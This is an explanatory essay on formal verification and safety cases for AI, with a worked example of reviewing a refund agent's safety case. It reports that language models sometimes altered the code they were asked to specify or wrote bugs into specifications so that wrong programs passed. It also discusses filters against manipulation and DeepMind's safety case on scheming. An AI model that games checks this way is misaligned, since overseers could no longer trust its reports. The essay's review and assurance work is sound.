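A hard cap limits how much damage an action can do. Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent, built on a language model, a prepaid card with £500 on it. The bank's software refuses any payment that would take the balance below zero, so card losses can't exceed £500 unless somebody adds money, however badly the agent chooses. The card limits total spending, so splitting a purchase doesn't get around it. The hospital's dose limit was weaker because it applied to each order and not to the patient's daily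 total. But the card can't stop the agent from sending an email that commits the company to a contract.

A takeover controller is useful when the complex part of a system must control it most of the time. In one such arrangement, called a Simplex architecture, a complex controller, perhaps a neural network, runs the machine. A simple monitor tracks the machine's state and hands control to a simple backup while the backup can still bring the machine to safety. The team verifies only the monitor and the backup, which may be a few dozen lines of code. Teuber and colleagues proved that a network satisfies a braking rule, whereas a monitor could enforce the same rule even on a network that violates it.

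### A worked example with a tank

Suppose a tank holds 1,000 litres of a toxic liquid and the hazard is an overflow. A neural network sets the inflow anywhere from 0 to 20 litres a second. The network has learned to predict demand from hundreds of measurements and is too large to verify.

The engineers put a small program between the network and the inlet valve. Once a second it reads the level *L*. If *L* is at most 940 litres, it passes on the network's setting. If *L* is higher, it keeps signalling the valve to close until a reading is 940 or lower. The valve takes up to two seconds to shut.

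The property is that the level never exceeds 1,000 litres. Suppose a reading is at most 940. At most 20 litres can flow in during the next second, so the next reading is at most 960. If that reading is 940 or lower, the same argument applies again. If it is higher, the program starts to close the valve. At most 2 × 20 = 40 litres can flow in before the valve is shut, so the level stops at 1,000 or below. Therefore, if the level starts at 940 or lower, it never exceeds 1,000, even if the network was trained to cause a flood.

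Like the format constraint on the hospital's drug orders, this guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights. The difference is that the event it rules out is the hazard itself. It still needs linking premises:

| Premise | How it could be false | How the staff could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor gives the true level. | It sticks at 500 litres while the tank fills. | Compare it with a second sensor of a different type. |
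| The inflow never exceeds 20 litres a second. | Somebody installs a larger pump. | Measure the flow with the valve fully open, and repeat this after any change to the pipes. |
| The valve shuts within two seconds. | Sediment slows it down. | Time it every month. |
| Nothing except the program can move the valve. | The network has a second connection to the valve, or a technician bypasses the program. | Trace the wiring and inspect it after repairs. |
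| A closed valve is safe. | The liquid cools another part of the plant, which then overheats. | Analyse the hazards of the whole plant. |

Some of the premises are numerical, so engineers who doubt them can adjust the design. If the sensor may read 15 litres too low, they lower the threshold from 940 to 925. If the valve takes ten seconds to shut instead of two, 200 litres can flow in while it closes, and the threshold has to be 1,000 − 20 − 200 = 780. The guarantee leaves part of the tank unused. If the threshold is so low that frequent shutdowns reduce production, staff have a reason to bypass the program, as repair crews did with the lift.

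The last premise is the hardest to check, and it limits the method. The tank has a simple safe state, and so does a car that can stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A chatbot could always fall back on sending no reply, but its monitor would have to decide which replies are dangerous, and nobody has a formula for that as simple as *L* > 940.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A group of researchers has proposed applying the same approach to AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, among them Seshia, describe a family of methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be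 a probability, so it has the form

P*ᵂ*(the system violates the specification) ≤ ε,

where *W* is the world model and ε is a small number. The tank is a very small example. Its world model consists of the limits on the inflow and the valve, its specification is that *L* never exceeds 1,000, and ε is 0.

The probability is calculated inside *W*, so it leaves out the chance that *W* is wrong in a way that matters. That chance is part of the remaining risk in the bound discussed earlier. In the tank example, a technician with a stopwatch can test the part of *W* that concerns the valve. For a general-purpose AI system, *W* might have to include people, markets and microbes.

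This is the main objection in Hatfield-Dodds's *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, says he likes formal verification but has seen many papers overclaim. He thinks the proposal hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because its supporters now have to convince everyone that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

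His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of human DNA does, and he thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A machine could instead be required to prove only that it never makes a sequence on a list of known dangerous ones. That would be a useful interlock, but the machine could still make dangerous sequences missing from the list.

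He further objects that language models are too large for verification tools, and that a proof treating a model's rounded arithmetic as exact may be irrelevant to the real model. These problems matter less when the verifier checks each proposed action, as the tank's program does, instead of the network. He also doubts that people could avoid these problems by using AI only to write verified software, because machine learning will do some jobs better than any explicit program. Somebody will ask a tool which action to take and then connect it to a robot.

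Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes a similar case at greater length. Dickson argues that a proof concerns symbols, not the physical world, and that the most feared threats, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model well. Even with a good model, people would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. A guarantee about a physical device also lasts only as long as somebody keeps inspecting the device.

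Defenders of the proposal can reply that a crude world model may be enough, as it was for the lift and the tank. But for a system that gives medical advice, a crude model would be certain to be true only if it allowed almost any effect on the patient, so the verifier could prove almost nothing with it.

A better reply is that every safety argument relies on a model of the world, and the proposal makes people write theirs down. An evaluator who concludes from 100 failed attacks that a model is safe has also assumed something about the attackers. If the assumption is part of a formula, a critic can dispute it. This advantage partly answers Hatfield-Dodds, since writing a world model is a way of doing the threat modelling he recommends. But it's an argument for the world model more than for the proof. A team could write the same assumptions in ordinary language without a verifier, and would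 then be less likely to present the result as a guarantee.

The best-documented progress since 2024 has been in verifiers rather than world models. Dalrymple directed a programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, at ARIA, a British government research agency. Clark Barrett, another co-author of the proposal and one of the researchers behind *Reluplex*, has co-founded &Truth, which wants to use AI to verify ordinary software. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes it as one of several start-ups that hope to do in hours or days what takes human experts years. Metz adds that somebody must still write the specification first, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program. Software is easier to model than the wider world because its world model is mostly a description of a processor and an operating system.

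### Proofs that machines write

Making proofs easier to produce could remove one cause of the streetlight effect, since a team has less reason to settle for an easy property if a hard one takes little more work to prove. Two projects from 2026 give some idea of how much this could help.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts and Beyond*, present ACCORD, a system in which language models write both the specifications and the proofs for C programs. They proved memory safety for all 259 functions they applied it to, including parts of an industrial cryptographic library. They also proved functional correctness, meaning that the code computes the right result, for two components, a red-black tree (a structure for storing sorted data) and ML-DSA (a method of signing messages). Together these contain 64 of the functions. The ML-DSA proofs depend on several assumptions and don't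 show that the code always finishes.

The effort of proving is probably only one reason for this difference. Memory safety means the same thing for every function, but correctness requires a separate definition of the right answer for each component. A red-black tree has a textbook definition, and ML-DSA has a published standard with explicit algorithms, but most software has neither.

Even for a single function, a machine can produce a weak statement that it can prove. Li and colleagues give the example of a function that adds a number to a list. The first contract guaranteed only that a list exists afterwards, which isn't enough to prove anything about the list's length in a program that calls the function. The revised contract is more useful because it guarantees that the result is the old list with the new number at the front. Both contracts pass the proof checker.

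ACCORD looks at how functions are used together, which exposes contracts that guarantee too little, and then has people compare the contracts with the requirements. The reviewers needed about 26 hours in total for about 500,000 lines of proofs and specifications. In one library, a machine-written contract required callers to choose an algorithm before supplying random data. The function's own proof didn't need that condition, so a reviewer looked into it and found that if callers supplied the data first, the program could store an empty buffer and later try to read 16 bytes from it. The library's developers have since fixed the fault.

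The second project, OSS-Verify, avoids writing specifications. Many open-source libraries already come with a fuzz harness, a short program that passes random data to the library to check whether it crashes. Anthropic and the company Theorem turned each harness into a theorem that the program never crashes on any input below 64 megabytes, and had Claude prove it. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, report that the project covered 239 harnesses in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach.

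Lim and colleagues object that nobody wrote the harnesses to be specifications. They illustrate this with a small stream-reading library written for the purpose. Its harness opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it, and this never crashes. But the library limits each read to the stream's total length instead of the remaining length. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more, the second read runs from byte 40 to byte 80, 16 bytes past the end. An ordinary program would read in pieces like this, and the theorem about the harness doesn't cover it.

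For 29 of the real libraries, Lim and colleagues counted how many of the functions available to other programs appear in the harness, and the average was 22.1 per cent. Their own harnesses, which make calls in any permitted order, reached 89.3 per cent. However, they are promoting a rival method, and they haven't proved their own harnesses, a task they expect to be much harder. The 22.1 per cent figure may also understate what OSS-Verify achieved, if developers aimed the original harnesses at the functions most exposed to attackers.

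OSS-Verify chose its property because existing harnesses made it easy to check. The choice is still defensible, because a crash on an outsider's input is a real fault and the search found many. The danger is that calling a whole library "verified" suggests more than was proved. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Anthropic itself stresses that the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in each proof, and that verified software can still have bugs.

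### Specifications that machines write

If proofs are easy to produce and specifications are scarce, the obvious next step is to have AI write the specifications too. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, examined 14,936 specifications of Java functions that a verifier had accepted. Language models wrote 95 per cent of them, and two older tools that don't use language models produced the rest. Overall, 22.7 per cent put no condition on the function's result. In 840 cases, or 5.6 per cent, a language model had changed the program, usually the body of the function it was supposed to specify.

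They then tested the accepted specifications on correct results and on results they had altered. Only 35.6 per cent both allowed most of the correct results and rejected most of the wrong ones. One function swaps the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A". Its specification required a lower-case letter to become some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q", and it did not restrict the result for capitals. Several of the models were old by 2026 standards, and newer coding agents wrote better specifications when Misu and colleagues gave them these test results as feedback.

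Houdini, one of the two older tools, had the highest pass rate in their comparison. It starts with many candidate statements made from templates and deletes every one that the verifier refutes. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted its output for 94.2 per cent of functions, compared with 68.3 per cent for the best language model set-up. The surviving statements are true of the program, but the process doesn't check whether they matter.

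Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, found a worse problem than specifications that leave too much open. They took 1,403 short C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 903 gave wrong answers. Three language models wrote specifications from the contest's task description and one program at a time, without being told whether the program was right. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification, because it doesn't do what the task requires.

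Only about a quarter of the attempts on wrong programs produced a specification that Wang and colleagues classed as faithful. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the wrong program passed verification. The specification was too weak to expose the bug in 74 of those, and in the other 111 the model had written the bug into the specification, so the program matched it.

The correct programs passed in 277 of 1,500 attempts, or 18.5 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for the wrong ones. If right and wrong programs were equally common, about 27 per cent of the programs that passed would be wrong. In the study, where wrong programs were more common, the figure was 40 per cent. These results are probably worse than the best available, because Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and limited each verification to 30 seconds.

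One of their examples shows why a tool that looks for successful proofs favours specifications that stay close to the code. A task defines a diamond-shaped figure step by step, starting from a single cell and adding all the neighbouring cells each time. The program correctly computes the number of cells directly as 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When a model was given only the program, it copied this formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it immediately. It would also have accepted the copy if the program's formula had been wrong. When the model was also given the task, it wrote the step-by-step definition, in which figure *n* has 4(*n* − 1) more cells than the one before. The verifier couldn't prove that this definition matches the program's formula, because the proof needs an induction it couldn't do automatically.

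Wang and colleagues let the models revise their specifications after seeing the verifier's result. Across the three models, the share of faithful specifications for wrong programs rose from 25 to 29.5 per cent. GPT-5.5, the strongest model by most of their measures, produced slightly fewer of these with revision than without it.

Anthropic has measured how much an AI model's ability to find bugs depends on being given the right property to check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule its program was supposed to follow. In one method, the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to give an informal, step-by-step argument that the code was correct, and looked for places where the argument failed. It found all 21 bugs when the researchers told it the rule, and eight when it had to work out the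 rule from the code.

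## How reviewers can detect the substitution

A safety case reviewer has a harder version of Claude Mythos 5's task, because nobody supplies the rule that matters. The safety case states the property the team proved, and the reviewer has to work out which property the team needed. Six checks can help, and most don't require reading the proofs.

### A one-page safety case for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop plans to let a language-model agent answer customers and issue refunds. The table contains the shop's whole safety case. This example is invented, including all later figures about the shop.

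| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The refund agent is safe to use with customers. |
| System | The agent has three tools: one looks up an order, one refunds an order, and one passes the conversation to a member of staff. An input filter, which is a small classifier, blocks messages that try to manipulate the agent. |
| Hazards | (1) The agent pays a refund that isn't due. (2) It refuses a refund that is due. (3) It gives one customer another customer's personal details. |
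| JSON proof | Every output is valid JSON, so the payment software never receives a malformed command. |
| Tool-list proof | The agent calls only the three listed tools, so it can't take an unauthorised action. |
| Filter proof | The filter is locally robust at radius 0.05 around 412 known attacks, so attackers can't get past it by rewording them. |
| Conclusion | Formal verification shows that the hazards are under control. |

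The filter reads embeddings, as the classifiers in the safeNLP benchmark do, so the proof covers changes of up to 0.05 to each number in an embedding.

### Look for hazards without a property

The reviewer asks for the hazard list and draws a grid with a row for each hazard and a column for each proven property. A box gets a tick only if the property would make that hazard less likely. In the refund case, the JSON column has no ticks, because a wrong refund can be valid JSON. The tool-list column has none either, since the refund tool and the lookup tool are both on the list. The filter might prevent some undue refunds, so it gets one doubtful tick. The rows for refused refunds and leaked details are empty.

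An empty row is not necessarily a fault, because tests or staff checks may cover the hazard. A good answer gives the evidence for each row or names the person who has accepted the risk.

A team can defeat this check by writing the hazard list to match its proofs. If the shop had listed "the agent sends a malformed command" as its only hazard, the grid would look complete. Reviewers can protect themselves by drafting their own list before they read the developer's, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Their own analysis also covered a hazard outside that argument, severe harm caused by ordinary unreliability rather than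 a hidden goal. For the refund agent, a reviewer's list might add the hazard that the agent tells a customer it is safe to keep using a recalled heater.

### Write out the linking premises

For each proof, the reviewer completes the sentence "this property controls the hazard only if…" and asks for evidence that the condition holds. The tool-list proof controls undue refunds only if every refund the agent makes with the refund tool is due, which is the safety requirement itself. When the missing premise is as strong as the claim it supports, the proof adds almost no support for the claim.

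The filter proof needs several premises:

- The verifier really ran on the current version of the filter. Kobeissi's audit of libcrux checked the same kind of premise.
- The filter recognises the 412 original messages as attacks.
- Rewording a message moves its embedding by no more than 0.05.
- New attacks resemble the ones that the shop collected.

Each of these is narrower than the claim, and the shop can test this. Suppose staff write 1,000 rewordings of the 412 attacks and only 30 stay within the radius. The proof then doesn't cover the other 970, and the phrase "by rewording them" must be removed.

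Published guidance already asks for part of this. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. It requires formal properties to be "a sufficient representation" of the safety requirements, with a written justification. Hawkins and colleagues point out that robustness to pixel changes of less than 0.06 is little evidence of how a network performs in rain, and that a robustness radius is meaningful only when engineers translate it into real terms such as steering angles. But the guidance also lists a local robustness proof among its examples of verification evidence, so a team could cite that example and ignore the warning.

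The usual way to get round this check is to write a vague premise, such as "the tools are appropriate", that nobody could show to be false. Another way is to cite a source that doesn't support the premise, so reviewers have to read the references. In the DeepMind case, one premise was that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the stated evidence was "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and Bloomfield's team found only a short paragraph with an analogy to human employees, and no formal threat model or worked examples.

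### Describe an unsafe system that would pass

The reviewer now tries to design the worst system that still has every proved property. For the shop, this could be an agent that refunds every order in full, whatever the customer writes, but still produces valid JSON and calls only listed tools. A filter that labels every message harmless is locally robust everywhere, like the toy network that ignored its input.

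This search often produces proofs that hold vacuously, and AMLAS contains an example. Hawkins and colleagues begin with a requirement that a car's detector identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. They translate this into a requirement that "all bounding boxes produced" be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary, where a bounding box is the rectangle that the detector draws round a person. A detector that never draws a box meets this requirement. Later they add that the detector must identify the presence of people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If accuracy means the share of all frames that the detector gets right, and only 5 per cent of the test frames contain a person, a detector that never draws a box scores 0.95 and meets this requirement too.

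AMLAS also tells engineers to validate their requirements, either by expert review or by simulating a system that meets them and observing the results. The simulation is close to this check, but it works only if the engineers simulate a system that meets the requirements while behaving badly in ways they allow. A sensible detector would draw boxes of the right size, so the gap in the requirements would stay hidden.

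Reviewers can test a safety argument against real events instead of imagined systems. DeepMind's argument relied on the claim that a misaligned model needs both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. Barrett and Bloomfield's team looked for severe harm without stealth. They found the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the 2012 case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million when its faulty software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. Knight's loss falls below the team's $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike is a clean counterexample. Both were accidents, but they show how much damage a single change can do when ordinary controls fail to stop it.

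Developers will often object that their system is nothing like the reviewer's hypothetical unsafe system. They may be right, but the safety claim then depends on the evidence for that difference, so the argument should include it. A good answer shows that every unsafe system the reviewer can describe breaks a premise that somebody has checked, as any overflow of the tank in the earlier example would.

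A team may also respond to each counterexample by adding a small property that rules it out, such as requiring the filter to block at least one message. The reviewer can then describe a filter that blocks exactly one. After two or three rounds of this, it is better for the reviewer to ask for a property derived from the hazard.

### Ask when the property and its numbers were fixed

AMLAS has engineers identify hazards first, then give the machine-learning component its share of the system's safety requirements, turn those into requirements on the model, and only then write formal properties. The full process produces 34 pieces of evidence, so a reviewer can compare their dates to check whether engineers followed this order. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) follows the process for a pedestrian emergency-braking system. This one example shows that engineers can complete the process, but not that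 it leads to better properties than other methods would.

In the refund case, the reviewer asks for the version history of the radius. It was 0.2 in March, when the verifier could prove robustness for 9 per cent of the attacks, and 0.1 in April. The team settled on 0.05 in May, the day after a run with that value proved robustness for most of the attacks. Nobody had written down a reason. The tool-list property dates from the week the shop's supplier began to offer tool lists.

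A late change to a property can be legitimate, as when Katz and colleagues reconsidered one ACAS Xu property. Reviewers can judge a change by whether the reason for it comes from the system's use or from the tool. They can ask what would make the team choose a different number. The hospital would replace its 40 mg limit if the drug's safe dose changed, while the shop would change its radius if it bought a faster computer.

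Checking dates is easy to fool, because people can write a reason afterwards and will probably believe it. Engineers who know their verifier well may also choose a provable radius the first time, so the record shows no later change. Dates can therefore give reviewers reason to suspect the substitution, but not to rule it out.

### Ask which properties the team tried and failed to prove

A safety case lists successes, so the reviewer asks for the verifier's logs. The shop's logs show that the team ran the filter proof on 500 attacks, not just the 412 in the safety case. The verifier timed out on 61 and found counterexamples for 27. The timeouts are not very informative, but each counterexample is a tiny change to an attack's embedding that changes the filter's answer. The sentence in the safety case is true of the 412 attacks but leaves out the counterexamples, which are the most informative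 results.

The logs also show that the engineers abandoned a property after the verifier refuted it. The property was that refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. If a customer sends two requests at the same moment, the agent can look up the order twice before either refund appears in the records, and then pay both. Fixing this would have required changing another team's payment program, so the engineers moved on to properties they could prove without help. The abandoned property is much closer to the first hazard than any of the three properties in the safety case.

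The reviewer can ask the team for a list of every property it tried to prove, with the outcome of each attempt and what the team did about it. A team can keep this list short by never attempting anything difficult, so the reviewer should also ask the engineers, preferably one at a time, which property they would most like to have proved. If nobody tried to prove it, the reviewer should ask why.

### Delete the proof

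Finally, the reviewer disregards each proof and asks how much the estimate of risk changes. The agent still has its tool list and filter, but the team must justify them without the proof.

The shop ran a trial of 10,000 conversations, and staff checked all of them. They found 40 undue refunds, no malformed commands and no calls to unlisted tools. Removing the JSON proof changes nothing, because the payment software rejects malformed commands anyway. Removing the filter proof also changes nothing, because the 40 undue refunds already include every case in which the filter let an attack through. The tool-list proof has some value, because without it the trial shows only that there are at most about 3 unlisted calls per 10,000 conversations, at 95 per cent confidence. The three proofs together therefore rule out at most about 3 of 43 harmful conversations per 10,000.

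Of the 40 undue refunds, 25 were double payments. The abandoned property would have prevented all of those.

Deleting proofs one at a time can mislead reviewers when two safeguards do the same job. If the payment software also refused unlisted tools, removing either the tool-list proof or the evidence about the payment software wouldn't change the result, but removing both would. Reviewers should therefore also delete proofs in groups. A more basic weakness is that the test depends on numbers someone has to supply, and a team that likes its proof can exaggerate how worried it was before it had one.

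Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) show how demanding such numbers become in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They took a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks with seven parts, all of which had to be true. They needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part to have 95 per cent confidence in the whole, because seven doubts of 0.7 per cent add up to about 5 per cent. They expected developers to find this very hard, but thought that making the estimates could still improve a safety case. A year later, two members of Barrett and Bloomfield's team weighed DeepMind's evidence by asking whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They too found the exercise valuable, but its outputs were not directly useful. A rough ranking of the proofs is enough for this check.

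### The narrower claim

After the review, the shop changes the system as well as the document. Its payment program now handles refunds one at a time, records each one before paying it, and enforces a limit on the price of an order and another on the day's total. The program is short enough to verify. The new claim reads:

> Until 31 March, the agent may refund up to the price paid on each order and up to £2,000 a day in total. We have proved that the payment program keeps to both limits, assuming that the agent has no other way to pay out money, that the order database holds the right prices, and that nobody alters the daily total. Within these limits, the agent paid 15 refunds that weren't due and refused 30 that were in a second trial of 10,000 conversations. Customers can always ask for a member of staff. The agent never gave out another customer's details in that trial, so we estimate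 that it does so in fewer than 3 conversations in 10,000. We don't know how well the filter stops attacks unlike the 500 that we collected.

This is longer and less impressive than "the refund agent is safe", but a manager can use it. The agent can't pay out more than £730,000 in refunds in a year. If it handles a million conversations, the trial result is consistent with up to 300 leaks of personal details, which may now be the shop's most serious problem. The original case listed leaks as a hazard but included no evidence about them.

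### Recording doubts as defeaters

Each check raises doubts, and somebody has to make sure that the developer deals with them. *Assurance 2.0* calls these doubts defeaters when they are written down. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim is false, such as the 40 undue refunds. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence, for instance by showing that the verifier never ran. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but challenges the step from it to the claim, as in "Every call can go to a listed tool while the refund is still wrong." Most doubts about substitute properties are undercutting, so rerunning the proof doesn't uncover them.

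*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes software that tracks these doubts. When a reviewer attaches a doubt to any part of the argument, the software treats that part, and every claim above it up to the top claim, as unsupported. The case stays open until the developer refutes the doubt with evidence, changes the system or the argument, or accepts the doubt as a residual risk and justifies that decision. The reviewer doesn't need to prove that the system is dangerous.

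The option to accept a risk is the weak point. If the shop accepted "the filter may miss new attacks" with a plausible one-sentence justification, the software would let it close the case. Reviewers could therefore begin with the list of accepted risks. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, or defeater, with its severity, the assumptions behind it and the reason for including or dismissing it, so that others can audit a dismissal. It also warns of defeaters that serve mainly to inflate confidence. A developer can look thorough by raising an easy doubt and refuting it at length.

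Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby explicitly leave aside how to search for defeaters. They compare that search to hazard analysis, and the six checks are one way to do the search. Their main example concerns an electrician's new light. The bulb, switch and wiring are fine, but a doubt shows that "working" should include working next month, so the electrician must revise the claim. The example explains the rules well, but it doesn't test whether reviewers who follow them find more faults.

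In eliminative argumentation, developed by Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein, a team starts from a hazard, such as "the agent pays a refund that isn't due", and tries to refute every way it could happen, rather than supporting the claim that "the agent pays only refunds that are due". The agent might misread an order, a customer might lie, an attacker might manipulate the agent, or two requests might arrive together. Any one of these is enough to cause the hazard, so the team has to refute them all. This makes substitution harder, because a proof about JSON refutes none of them. Engineers have reported using the method successfully on real systems. But the conclusion depends on a complete list, and the inventors' measure of confidence counts how many of the identified doubts the team has eliminated, so a team that thinks of three doubts and eliminates them all looks better than one that thinks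 of ten and eliminates nine.

Published papers suggest that few engineers write down their doubts about safety arguments. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports a search of two decades of papers for safety arguments that included such doubts, known as defeaters. The researchers often found partial safety cases that didn't mention defeaters. Even after adding their own arguments for small drones, they had only six safety arguments, from ten papers.

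### How well reviewers find flaws

No experiment has tested whether the six checks, used together, help reviewers. The best data on how people review safety arguments come from small, old studies. Before Greenwell and colleagues compiled their list of fallacies, two of them independently read three real safety cases and marked faulty reasoning, then discussed the results and agreed on a final list.

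| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing Europe's whole airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

In the case about vertical spacing, all four flaws that both reviewers found were premises that didn't support the conclusions drawn from them. For example, the argument gave four premises for the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of them stated only that parts of the training had been specified. This is a substitution in ordinary prose. Reviewer B marked 15 such passages, while reviewer A marked the first few and then stopped because they repeated the same inference. The reviewers agreed on none of the other 13 flaws in that case.

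The airspace case is more encouraging. Its argument treated each region separately and ignored handoffs between controllers. This is a fallacy of composition, which the hospital's engineers also committed. Both reviewers caught both instances in the two-page airspace argument, but two instances are very little evidence.

Nobody had planted these flaws, so their true number is unknown, but the overlap between reviewers allows a rough estimate. In the airspace case, reviewer B found 4 of the 10 flaws that reviewer A found, or 40 per cent. If B found 40 per cent of all the flaws, and B found 8, there were 20 in total. The two reviewers found 14 different flaws, so both missed about 6. Some flaws are likely easier to spot than others, which would increase the overlap and make this estimate too low.

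Research on software inspection, where people search documents for faults, suggests how to organise a review. In one set of experiments, reviewers with a checklist found no more faults than reviewers with no method, while those who followed a specific scenario found more. This held for both students and professionals. Group meetings didn't help overall, because groups dropped about as many faults as they added. In another experiment, nine teams each had a 35 per cent chance of finding a fault. If their misses had been independent, together they should have found 1 − 0.65⁹, or about 98 per cent of the faults. They found 78 per cent, probably because the teams had similar training and missed the same things. If safety reviews work the same way, giving each of the six checks to a different person as a task, and choosing people with different backgrounds, is better than circulating all six as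 a form.

Newer studies do plant flaws, though in research papers. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserts a realistic flaw into an experiment from a published paper to test whether AI models notice it. To check the test itself, human reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side, without being told which is which, and choose the sounder one. They then see the flaw and judge whether it was fair and consequential. A similar study could pair a refund case that has the double-payment property with one that has the JSON property instead. Reviewers who guessed would be right half the time, so the study would need enough pairs to tell skill from luck.

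*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) reports that programs that write reviews failed to detect errors researchers had introduced into the logic of accepted papers. The researchers caution that these artificial errors probably differ from the errors real authors make, so a program that catches the artificial ones might still do poorly in practice.

Experts don't readily agree about doubts either. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports low agreement between two safety experts who rated defeaters, or doubts about a safety argument, written by a language model. It proposes training a classifier to do the rating instead, and reports more consistent results. But a classifier can be consistently wrong, and consistency is easier to measure than whether a doubt is a good one.

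### Reviewers who understand less than the system does

Some of these checks are harder than others for a reviewer who can't follow what the system does. Listing hazards and inventing unsafe systems both take imagination, and a more capable system may find a route to harm that no reviewer would think of. Asking when the team chose a number, or which proofs failed, takes only access to records, so these two checks would work equally well on a system that nobody understands, as long as people, not the system under review, keep the records.

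Such a reviewer can also refuse some kinds of evidence. Barrett and Bloomfield's team found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported narrow claims, such as that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. The tests only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in use. DeepMind also hadn't shown that the model was trying its best. The team argued that observing the behaviour of a system whose workings are hidden can't by itself justify a decision with such high stakes. A reviewer who accepts this can ask for limits outside the system. For example, the shop's reviewer can check, without understanding the language model, that a short payment program stops at £2,000.

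Another AI model can help search for doubts about a safety case. *CoDefeater* (2024) tried this as an aid to analysts in two case studies. But a reviewer who is weaker than the assistant then has to judge it. One way is to plant known faults in the safety case before the assistant searches it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 4 real ones. If it is equally good at finding both kinds, there are about 5 real faults, so about 1 remains. If real faults are harder to spot, more remain, and the reviewer can't tell how many from the planted ones.

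### Reviewers paid by the developer

A reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to accept a weak answer. None of the studies above compared paid reviewers with independent ones, so it is unclear how much this affects safety cases. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that people from outside the company search for defeaters, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. These people may have fewer loyalties to the company, but it can still be the one paying them.

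Paid reviewers can still arrange their work to leave less room for goodwill. They can send their own hazard list to a third party before opening the developer's documents, agree on a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict, and insist on the right to publish what they could not assess. They can leave a doubt open until the developer answers it in writing. The checks on dates and failed proofs are especially useful because another reviewer can later check the same logs for anything the first one missed.

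Confidential evidence makes the substitution harder to detect. Barrett and Bloomfield's team suggest that developers at least state that the evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument, and let trusted outsiders see it. The team's six members worked mostly from public documents, each for about one day a week over three months. That was enough to question the theory behind the case, but they never learned whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the model's release, which a reviewer employed by the developer could have asked.
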